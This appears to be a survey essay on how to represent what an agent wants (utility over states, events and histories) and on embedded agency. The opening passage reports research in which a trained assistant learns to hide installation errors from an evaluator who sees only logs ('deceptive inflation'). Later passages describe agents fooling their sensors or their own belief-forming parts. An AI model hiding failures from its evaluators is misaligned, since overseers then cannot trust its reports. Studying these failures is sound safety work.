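In one of their examples, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and then decides whether to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, in which case a failure subtracts 6. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

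In the table's first situation, the installation works 50% of the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, it works 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks the chance is 90%.

| After installing the drivers | First situation: true value | First situation: apparent value | Second situation: true value | Second situation: apparent value |
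|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the assistant should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but it learns to hide them, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, it should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But because a short log would look suspicious, it learns to try anyway and log the errors, which is overjustification. With these values, hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/6. A more suspicious evaluator can therefore remove the incentive to hide errors, but may push the assistant to attempt installations it shouldn't.

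Lang and colleagues adjusted the standard method to account for the evaluator's limited view, and tested it with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. Across four settings, including both situations in the table, the standard method never learned the best policy, while the adjusted method learned it in three. It failed in the first situation, where the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses error messages, so the evaluator's choices can reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly favours suppressing errors can therefore fit those choices perfectly. The second situation has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the adjusted method's success there to luck.

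Outside a simulation, the algorithm would have to estimate the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in this estimate cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as the evaluator's choices leave no ambiguity of this kind. But they point out that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

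These examples are deliberately simple. Lang and colleagues also cite evidence from two 2024 studies of language models, one by Denison and colleagues and one by Wen and colleagues. They report that these studies found behaviour like deceptive inflation when feedback came from partial observations or from evaluators with limited time.

Evaluators might also ask the AI about the things they can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about how to get an AI to report what it knows. It starts with a prediction model that could show people a future that looks good but is bad. The research proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it would work poorly. The builder tries a series of richer datasets, and the breaker eventually answers with the problem of ontology identification, which is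 that even an AI willing to report everything it knew would have to express it in concepts that the evaluator shares.

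## Is a function on world states the right way to write down what an agent wants?

Behaviour is often the only evidence of what an agent wants, but it is weak evidence because every policy is optimal for some utility function.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any policy $\pi$ and, for each complete history $h$, define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ could have produced every action in } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

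Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to histories in which every action follows a policy $\pi$, and 0 to all others. An agent that follows $\pi$ is then certain to get a utility of 1, whatever its environment does, and no policy can do better. For example, a caregiver who sings at every step, even when the baby has been screaming for hours, acts optimally if histories in which the caregiver only ever sings have utility 1 and all others have utility 0.

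*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version of this for agents that see the state. In each state, it gives a reward of 0 to any action that a given policy might take and −1 to any other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, but if it chooses at random, others are optimal too. For example, a caregiver who tosses a coin to decide between feeding and singing gets the same reward as one who always feeds.

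Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use the same idea to argue that a suitable reward function exists. They consider the set $H$ of all histories in which an AI behaves as its user intends. If the AI gets a reward every few steps exactly when its history is in $H$, its optimal policy keeps its history in $H$. Like the history-based rewards that Everitt and colleagues describe, this works only if some policy can reliably stay in $H$. Leike and colleagues add that people may still fail to find such a function in practice, because a learned reward model might be too small to represent it, need too much data, or generalise badly.

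$U_\pi$ is uninformative as a description of what an agent wants. Writing it down requires already knowing the policy, and it adds no predictions to those the policy gives. If any function on histories is allowed, even a rock maximises a utility function, the one that assigns 1 to lying still, so we learn nothing about an agent from being told that it has one.

The construction also hides the difference between doing something and trying to bring it about. Suppose twitch-bot, the machine from the first section that only twitches, runs on a battery. An agent that planned to twitch as often as possible would pause to recharge. Twitch-bot keeps twitching until its battery runs out for good, and $U_\pi$ makes this optimal by giving 0 to every history that contains a pause.

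This affects a common argument about very capable agents. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. People often defend such conditions by pointing out that an agent that breaks them can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. A trader can lead it from an apple to a cherry, then to a banana and back to an apple, leaving it three cents poorer with the same fruit. If the agent cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with, it has made a mistake. But if its utility depends on the whole history, it may value that sequence of swaps at more than three cents, in which case the trades were not a mistake.

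Defenders of the argument reply that nobody would get such an agent in practice. If people train a system on the results it achieves, training will penalise paths that go round in circles and waste resources. This is a good reply, but it relies on how people train the agent, because the theorem alone doesn't show that the agent cares about results.

Some behaviour can't be explained by a preference between states. Suppose a caregiver feeds a baby when it cries and otherwise ignores it, and the caregiver's utility depends only on whether the baby is hungry. A caregiver who prefers the baby sated should always feed it, since only feeding guarantees that. A caregiver who prefers the baby hungry should never feed it. Feeding the baby only when it cries is therefore optimal only if the caregiver doesn't care whether it is hungry. Most people would conclude that feeding takes effort, which makes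 the utility function depend on actions as well.

How much this excludes depends on what the state leaves out. If the state includes a record of everything the caregiver has heard and done, a function on states can represent anything a function on histories can, and $U_\pi$ is allowed again. A state-based utility function is therefore informative about an agent only if someone has fixed a limited description of the world in advance.

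### Can behaviour reveal what kind of thing an agent values?

Xu and Hubinger, whose four types of utility function appeared in the first section, argue that we can rarely tell from an agent's behaviour which type it has. An agent's policy amounts to a list of the actions it would take given its observations and internal state, and utility functions of several types can usually produce the same list.

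Their example is Alice, who values the state of the world. All her information comes through observation, so someone could try to explain her behaviour with a utility function on observations. Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation, which seems to count against this explanation, but they can suppose that she intensely dislikes the observation of entering one. They could defend a utility function on internal states in a similar way. Alice doesn't take drugs to make herself happy, so they suppose that she hates the state of having decided to take them.

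A utility function over actions alone can't explain Alice's behaviour, because she does different things at different times, but a function over actions and internal states can. For example, Alice would give her life for someone she loves, and an observer can say that she gets immense utility from the act of saving them when she believes they are in danger.

Xu and Hubinger also give a case in which behaviour does seem to rule out a type of utility function. The whole environment is one switch, and at each step the agent can flip it or do nothing. An optimal agent that preferred one position would leave the switch there. If an optimal agent flips the switch at every step, its utility function can't depend only on the switch's position.

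A reader objected that an agent with the same utility for both positions could do anything and still be optimal. Xu and Hubinger had dismissed such ties as having probability zero, which is true if the two utilities are random draws from a continuous range. In reply, they agreed that the argument needs an extra assumption, such as that no two possible courses of events have the same utility. They thought this was plausible for a complicated utility function in a very small world, but not for a simple function on the states of a large world.

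The goals people discuss usually rank some world states equally. A paperclip maximiser, for example, is indifferent to the position of almost every light switch. The example also assumes that the agent's preferences don't change over time, although Xu and Hubinger's definition lets utility depend on the time step. An agent that wanted the switch on at odd-numbered steps and off at even-numbered ones could flip it at every step and get what it wanted.

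### What could tell the types apart

An observer can choose between descriptions that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Xu and Hubinger compare this to classifying automata, which are simple symbol-reading machines. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same symbol can lead to several possible next states. Every such machine has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings but may need exponentially more states, so it is reasonable to call a machine nondeterministic when that description is much shorter. Similarly, the explanation that Alice values the world needs no special clauses about simulators and drugs, so an observer can prefer it.

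Xu and Hubinger admit that they don't know the right measure of simplicity for agents. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) supplies one for a limited family of history-based rewards. A reward machine is a small automaton whose current node records what has happened so far and determines which events earn a reward. For example, if a robot is rewarded for alternating between visits to the vaccine store and the clinic, its reward machine needs two nodes, one for each destination. In the paper, two reward machines are equivalent if their optimal policies respond identically to every history of states, and a machine is minimal if no equivalent one has fewer nodes. The number of nodes is a definite measure of simplicity, but an agent's designer may not have used the smallest machine.

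Requiring the utility function to be simple also makes the claim that an agent maximises utility somewhat informative again, because a simple utility function and a simple policy lead to different predictions. Suppose a traveller always takes the 8:15 train. We could describe this with a simple policy, "takes the 8:15", or a simple goal, "wants to be at work by nine". If the train is cancelled, only the goal suggests that the traveller will look for a bus. For someone who never lies, whatever the results, the policy is the simpler description. Whether very capable agents are more like the traveller or the person who never lies is an empirical question that the theorem about gambles doesn't settle.

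A second method is to change the link between the world and the agent's observations. Suppose someone offers to move Alice into the simulator while she sleeps, so that she never observes herself entering it. She should accept if she only dislikes that observation, and refuse if she cares about the world. If she refuses, the observer could add that she also hates the experience of agreeing to such offers. The observer can always add another clause that fits, but only after each refusal, whereas the claim that Alice cares about the world predicted both refusals.

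This test works only if the agent understands the change. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent that values observations but doesn't know it can fool its sensors will act just like one that values the world.

The third method is to examine the agent's program. The two paperclip agents in the first section, one valuing paperclips and the other a number in its own memory, might act identically for years, but anyone who could read their programs would see the difference. Xu and Hubinger therefore treat an agent's type as a fact about its mechanism.

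They conclude that training an agent by rewarding actions that people approve of also rewards it for creating situations in which people approve of its actions. The reward doesn't determine which of these the agent comes to value, so that depends on the tendencies of the training process. Leike and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "reward-result gap", which is the difference between the reward function that people train an agent on and the one its behaviour suggests it is optimising. The two can differ even if the training reward function is exactly right, for example because the agent explored too little to find the best policy.

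### Attaching value to events instead of worlds

Demski objects to a strict version of state-based utility, in which a computable function assigns a number to each complete physical description of the universe. Demski would instead start from the agent's point of view and assign expected values directly to events the agent can think about. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory of this kind, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms.

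In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, probabilities and utilities both belong to propositions, such as "the baby is crying". If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the utility of "$A$ or $B$" is their average, weighted by probability:

$$U(A \vee B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Broome (1990) illustrates this in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* with the example of a swim. The swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown. Suppose that a swim without cramp has utility 10, cramp without drowning has utility 0, and drowning has utility −1,000. If 1% of swimmers with cramp drown, cramp has utility −10. If 5% of swims lead to cramp, the swim has utility 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.

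Savage's better-known theory treats a swim like this as a final outcome with its own value. Broome objects that the swim's value, like that of almost anything, depends on what might follow. Bolker's axioms go further and assume that every proposition can be split into more specific ones, so the agent never has to evaluate a complete world. Broome grants, however, that complete possible worlds could plausibly be final outcomes, so his objection doesn't rule out a utility function on worlds.

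Savage's theory also requires preferences about impossible actions. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory uses only propositions that the agent considers possible, which can include propositions about what the agent will do.

Two of Bolker's axioms matter most. The averaging axiom places "$A$ or $B$" between $A$ and $B$ in the agent's preferences. The impartiality axiom concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are equally good, $C$ is better, and no two of them can be true together. If "$A$ or $C$" is exactly as good as "$B$ or $C$", then $A$ and $B$ must be equally probable. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every such $C$.

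Even complete knowledge of an agent's preferences may not reveal its beliefs. Suppose one agent thinks a batch of vaccine has a 50% chance of being good, and assigns utility 1 to a good batch and −1 to a spoiled one. A second agent thinks the chance is 75%, and assigns utilities of 2/3 and −2. For both, probability times utility is 0.5 for a good batch and −0.5 for a spoiled one. If nothing else matters to them, and they agree about how likely everything else is given a good batch and given a spoiled one, they rank all propositions in the same order. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that extra assumptions, such as unbounded utilities or direct judgements about which propositions are more probable, can remove this ambiguity.

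For a small POMDP, the theory changes very little. In the earlier example, a caregiver who had ignored a sated baby for one step and then heard crying put the chance of hunger at 47%. If hunger has utility −10, "the baby is crying" has utility −4.7 in that situation, though the crying itself does no harm. The expected utility of the caregiver's belief state is also −4.7. In general, anyone with probabilities and a utility function on worlds can calculate utilities for propositions by averaging.

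### Do events solve the problems of worlds?

Demski's first argument is that assigning utilities to events avoids the ontological crises described in the last section. A utility function on arrangements of quarks stops applying if physicists replace quarks with something else, but an agent that assigns a number directly to "these people are happy" can keep that number when its theory of physics changes.

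This helps the agent keep its old values, but it doesn't determine how the agent should value new distinctions. The last section described an agent that valued diamond before it knew that some carbon is carbon-14. Suppose "this is a diamond" has utility 1, and the agent now believes that 1% of diamonds are made of carbon-14. The formula requires only that the average stay at 1. The agent could give both kinds a utility of 1, or give the carbon-14 kind 0 and the ordinary kind about 1.01. Critics of Demski's proposal therefore say it also needs an account of how agents form new propositions and assign them values.

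They also reply that a utility function doesn't have to be about fundamental physics. It can use a coarse description, such as which people exist and how they are doing, while the agent uses its knowledge of physics to better predict what happens to them. The caregiver's utility function already uses a coarse description, with only the states "hungry" and "sated". Demski doubts that one such description will capture everything people value, because people move between different ways of seeing the world and may never finish reconciling them.

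The second argument is that some simple utility functions are not computable. A utility function is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy after reading only a finite part of the world's description. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program reading a day-by-day record of the world can stop as soon as it finds a press. Until then, a press could still come on a later day, so if the agent never presses the button, the program has to read forever and the function is not computable.

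An agent can still have a computable expectation. In Demski's example, the agent initially thinks it will press the button on day $t$ with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$, for $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and the other half is the chance that it never presses. After $n$ days without a press, the chance that it ever will is $1/(1+2^n)$, so its expected utility changes as follows:

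| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | −3.3 |
| 3 | 11% | −7.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −9.98 |

Pressing the button is worth 10 on any day, so the agent should press it at once. It can work this out without examining an infinite future.

A critic showed that this doesn't always work. Suppose someone picks a random computer program, and the button is pressed on day $n$ exactly if the program stops after $n$ steps. We can calculate the chance of a press on a particular day by running all the programs that are short enough to matter. But the chance that the button is ever pressed is the chance that a random program ever stops, and no algorithm can calculate that number to every desired accuracy. Moving from worlds to events therefore makes only some expectations computable.

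Other critics question whether a utility function has to be computable. For example, a general can often tell which of two moves makes victory more likely without being able to calculate the chance of victory. Demski agreed in the discussion that the essay had not made much of a case against utility functions as such, but said it had shown a possibly more useful alternative to one particular view of them. In the version Demski prefers, the agent has no fixed utility function. It keeps estimates of how good things are and revises them as it thinks, and the main requirement is that nobody can easily exploit these estimates.

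The Jeffrey–Bolker theory runs into a difficulty when an agent uses it to choose actions. Suppose the agent has noticed that it tends to clean the vaccine fridge on days when the vaccine has already spoiled. The theory then gives "I clean the fridge" a low utility because it is bad news, even though cleaning does no harm. Critics conclude that an agent should judge its actions by what they cause, not by what they are a sign of. Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to a theory of decision, but thinks it does not undermine the theory as an account of how good things are. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that an agent can keep Jeffrey–Bolker utilities and combine them with a causal rule for choosing actions.

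### AIXI with a utility function on histories

Wyeth and Hutter keep utility functions but define them on histories, so the designer needs no list of hidden states. They start from AIXI, the idealised agent used in several earlier arguments.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe. AIXI combines all of them into one prediction,

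$$\xi = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a hypothesis and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest program, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight, as in Hibbard's formula. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly, because it considers infinitely many programs, some of which never finish their calculations.

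Wyeth and Hutter replace the total reward with a general utility function $u(h)$. This raises the problem that some hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history. A program might print ten observations and then calculate forever without printing an eleventh. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to include them. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give a green light 50% and a red light 30%, and leave 20% unassigned.

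One can read this gap as death or as ignorance. On the death reading, the missing 20% is the chance that the history stops there. On the ignorance reading, the 20% could belong to green, red or any mixture of them, so the agent has a set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate this set with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. An agent that uses it assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses don't predict.

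Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, so an agent that always chooses action 1 gets a total of $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \ldots = 1$. An agent that always chooses action 2 collects the reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. On the death reading, its expected total is $2 \times (1/4 + 1/16 + \ldots) = 2/3$, so action 1 is better.

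On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that after its predictions run out it will get the lowest possible reward, which is 1 in this environment. Always choosing action 2 then gives the same total as action 1 plus an extra 1 at each step for which the prediction lasts, which comes to 4/3. Action 2 is now the better choice.

The table also shows what happens if the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards, which makes them −2 and −1.

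| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, original rewards | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, original rewards | 1 | 1.33 |
| Death, rewards lowered by 3 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Ignorance, rewards lowered by 3 | −2 | −1.67 |

On the death reading, lowering both rewards by the same amount reverses the choice. Death would now spare the agent negative rewards, so the agent prefers the action that might end the interaction. Earlier work on AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter cite, found that negative rewards can make such an agent suicidal. On the ignorance reading, lowering both rewards doesn't change the choice, because the agent expects the negative rewards to continue. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as death.

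Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a gap in AIXI's predictions usually coincides with a real chance of death. The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage, because if a program can approximate the utility function and the hypotheses from below, it can approximate the agent's expected utility from below too. This is not generally true on the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism. One could instead ignore hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

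To prove that an optimal policy exists, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, an agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ for first taking a certain action at step $t$, with no discounting. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so there is no best policy. The utility function in Demski's button example isn't continuous either, because a press in the distant future still changes the utility from −10 to 10. But it has an optimal policy, which is to press the button immediately, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist.

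Continuity also excludes $U_\pi$, the function that makes any chosen policy $\pi$ optimal, because a single departure from the policy in the distant future would lower the utility from 1 to 0. But we can replace $U_\pi$ with a continuous function that gives the agent $\gamma^t$ at each step $t$ if $\pi$ could have taken every action so far. The policy is still optimal for this function on either reading of the gap. Requiring continuity therefore rules out some utility functions without ruling out any behaviour.

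## What breaks when the agent is part of the world it models?

The agents described so far stand outside the world they act on, whether their utility functions concern states, events or histories. One example is Alexei, the video-game player from the first section, who can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Nothing in the game can change how he thinks. Demski and Garrabrant contrast him with Emmy, who is playing real life. Emmy is smaller than her world and is made of the same material as everything else in it. No screen or controller marks where she ends, and she can think about and change herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her "embedded".

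### When every hypothesis is wrong

An agent that is part of the world it models can't store a complete model of that world. The model would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would leave no memory for the rest of the world. The true world is therefore missing from the agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has, and many of its guarantees assume that one of them is true.

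Suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin, but it considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and starts with equal confidence in both. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails, and a lead of eight either way makes the agent 96% sure of one hypothesis. After 100 tosses, there is a 48% chance that it is at least 95% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is 94%. Because heads and tails keep overtaking each other, the agent will keep swinging between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other, however many tosses it sees.

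The agent's predictions suffer much less. It started with half its confidence in each hypothesis, so the probability it gives to any sequence of tosses is at least half of what the better hypothesis gives. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this kind of guarantee holds even if every hypothesis is false. But the guarantee only covers predictions of the tosses, so it doesn't protect an agent that cares about the coin itself. They warn that estimates of latent variables may be bad when none of the agent's hypotheses is true.

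An agent can also settle permanently on a hypothesis that leads to bad decisions. Suppose the vaccine agent from earlier has no lamp, and considers only two possible rates of good batches, 50% and 90%. The true rate is 70%, and the agent eventually learns the condition of every batch. Each good batch multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 1.8, and each spoiled one divides them by 5. In every ten typical batches, seven good ones multiply the odds by 61 and three spoiled ones divide them by 125, so the odds roughly halve. The agent becomes practically certain that only half the batches are good, and discards them all. Shipping them would have gained 0.1 per batch, and the agent would have done so if it had settled on 90%, although that rate is also wrong by 20 percentage points.

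Considering every computable environment does not fully protect AIXI from this problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that its predictions do nearly as well as those of any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. But the known results about the quality of its actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. AIXI can also consider so many hypotheses because it is far larger than any world it considers, which Emmy can't be.

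Even if Emmy has the right hypothesis, such as the true laws of physics, she might be unable to work out what it implies for tomorrow. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, so she can't apply the rule exactly without calculating that probability. One response, called logical induction, is to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims as well, and to require only that no quickly computable betting strategy can exploit those probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an early attempt.

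### Predicting one's own choice

An embedded agent's action is one more fact about the world, so a good enough model will predict it. This makes it surprisingly hard to compare actions. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, wants only money, and knows that it will take the $10. The expected utility of taking the $5, given that it does so, is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{take \$5}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[U \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{take \$5}}]}{\Pr(\text{take \$5})},$$

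where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{take \$5}}$ is 1 if the agent takes the $5 and 0 otherwise. The denominator is zero, so the formula gives no answer.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can take $5 when it could have taken $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let $X$ be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If there were a proof of $X$, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of $X$ would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $X$ would make $X$ true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement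 true, it can prove the statement itself. Given a long enough search, the agent therefore proves $X$ and takes the $5.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its actions avoids the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible comparisons. An agent might avoid turning right because it believes it would only do so if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Forcing it to try each action occasionally gives it real evidence, but sometimes only about the effect of a single random action, when it needs to know the effect of a policy. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The applicant won't get the job if they steal as a policy, even though a single random theft might go unpunished.

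Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world, which is to have it predict its actions and observations as a single sequence. They test this agent in an environment that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability the agent gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards so far falls towards zero, whereas the usual AIXI would keep it above a fixed positive number. This happens because the new agent also treats its actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so some sequences of actions can keep shifting its confidence between hypotheses.

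This failure may never occur in practice. The harmful sequences are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce one. They show that if the agent rescales its predictions to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment that never stops responding, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

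### An agent that events can alter

Emmy's memory, senses and calculations are physical processes that heat, damage or another agent can change.

Suppose the computer that runs the vaccine agent stands beside the fridge. Normal cooling saves vaccine worth 10 a day. Full power saves 11, but warms the computer, which then has a 1% chance per day of failing for good. Without the agent, the store saves nothing. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the options have these values:

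| Cooling | Value if the model leaves out the computer | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Full power | 1,100 | 553 |

The agent chooses full power. Its designer could prevent this mistake by adding a variable for whether the computer works, which an ordinary POMDP can include. But heat might also alter a calculation without stopping it, and allowing for every way this could happen is much harder. Hibbard proved that his agent would keep its utility function by assuming that nothing except the agent could alter its program, and an embedded agent can't rely on that.

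Emmy can also alter herself, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that for her there is no deep difference between keeping her goals and building a successor that shares them. Either way, she has to get some later part of the world to pursue what she now wants. If the successor is more intelligent, she has to trust it even though she can't predict exactly what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways this trust can go wrong. An agent that trusts a successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning runs into a contradiction, again because of Löb's theorem. If it trusts the successor without good reason, it may put off a task forever, because it can always leave the task to a later self.

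Parts of an agent can also work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge its success. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, it may find fooling the other part easier than achieving the goal. They concede that real agents don't divide so neatly.

### Where do observations come in?

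The standard model assumes that all observations arrive through one channel. The computer beside the fridge has a camera, but the room's temperature also affects its chips, and its calculations warm the room. If the store contained a second computer running the same program on the same data, the two would always act alike, and it would be unclear whether each controlled one set of actions or both.

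Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) try to describe agents without assuming fixed channels. In *Cartesian Frames*, they define a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. The same set of possible worlds can have many frames, so the boundary between agent and environment is a way of describing the world. For example, a company can be a single agent in one frame, while in another its sales department is the agent and everyone else is part of the environment.

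*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with an umbrella. In the simplest version, the agent has only the first two options in this table:

| Agent's option | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella | No rain, umbrella |
| Never carry | Rain, no umbrella | No umbrella |
| Carry only in rain | Umbrella | No umbrella |
| Carry only in sun | Rain, no umbrella | No rain, umbrella |

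An agent controls a fact if one of its options makes the fact true whatever the environment does, and another makes it false whatever the environment does. An agent that can always carry an umbrella or never carry one controls whether it carries an umbrella. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. To observe rain, the agent in the example would also need the options of carrying the umbrella only when it rains and carrying it only when it doesn't. The table shows what the agent's choices can depend on, but not how the information reaches it.

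Under these definitions, no agent can both control and observe the same fact. If an agent could both control and observe whether it carries an umbrella, it would need an option that meant "carry it if I'm not carrying it, and don't if I am", which is impossible.

The definitions also apply when the agent may not exist. If a meteor might hit the Earth before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls whether it carries an umbrella, because no option makes it carry one in every case. It can still ensure that it carries one if there is no meteor.

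Frames make the boundary movable, but someone still has to choose where to draw it. They also assume that an agent can freely choose between its options, so they give the agent with the two banknotes no way to work out what each choice would lead to. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full treatment of utility for later work.

### Is the best act in a coarse model still the best?

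Frames can also describe the same decision at different levels of detail. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent decides whether to ask for chocolate. It may find either apples or oranges, with or without chocolate. It enjoys both fruits equally and chocolate more. If the model records only how much the agent enjoys its snack, the four situations reduce to two, fruit alone or fruit with chocolate. Asking for chocolate is still the best choice, because the model leaves out only the kind of fruit, which doesn't matter to the agent.

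An agent can only consider a "small world", a simplified version of its situation. The statistician Leonard Savage saw that there is no obvious guarantee that the best act in a small world would also be best in a more detailed model. This is called the problem of small worlds.

In the vaccine example without a lamp, 80% of batches are good, and shipping everything has an expected utility of 0.40 per batch. But the model left out the fact that the delivery van gets warm on 20% of trips and spoils the vaccine. Only 64% of batches arrive in good condition, so the expected utility of shipping is 0.64 − 2 × 0.36 = −0.08, and the agent should discard every batch.

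A coarse model can still give the right answer if its utilities already average over the missing details. Here, shipping a good batch should have had utility 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 instead of 1. But to find that number, the agent needs a finer model or experience of what happens to the batches it ships. An agent that never learns the results has only the finer model, which also leaves things out. Garrabrant and colleagues point to work by the philosopher James M. Joyce on refining decision problems step by step, and they expect frames to be useful for this.

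### Agents computed by their own world

Another approach starts with a world and builds the agent inside it. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider worlds that follow the same local rule everywhere and can carry out any computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours.

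An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells, some for input, some for output and some for internal state. The rules of the grid run the agent's program, so the agent needs no special material. Its internal state is finite, so some behaviours are always too complex for it to produce.

This approach also shows when the usual boundary is exact. Predicting a cell one step ahead requires the 3 by 3 square around it, and predicting it two steps ahead requires the 5 by 5 square. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are exactly the surroundings that can affect the agent's internal state over some number of steps, the agent is equivalent to a policy in a POMDP, so the standard model correctly describes an embedded agent in that case. If something else can reach the internal state, as heat reaches the vaccine agent's chips, the proof doesn't apply.

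Their agents don't have utility functions on world states. They maximise "interactivity", which is

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}),$$

where "past" and "future" are records of the agent's inputs and outputs, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the future record, with or without the past one. Repeating one action forever scores low because that behaviour is simple, and random behaviour scores low because the past doesn't help to predict it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with more capacity can achieve more interactivity. For a practical version based on prediction errors, they prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning.

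That conclusion depends on the objective. A caregiver who only wants a baby never to be hungry, and doesn't mind the effort, can feed it at every step and has nothing more to learn. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every embedded agent must keep learning, though an agent with a harder goal in a large world may have to. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a more general objective with explicit budgets for observation, action, computation and memory, but it is a research plan, not a theory of what such agents would do.

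### Beliefs about a universe that includes the believer

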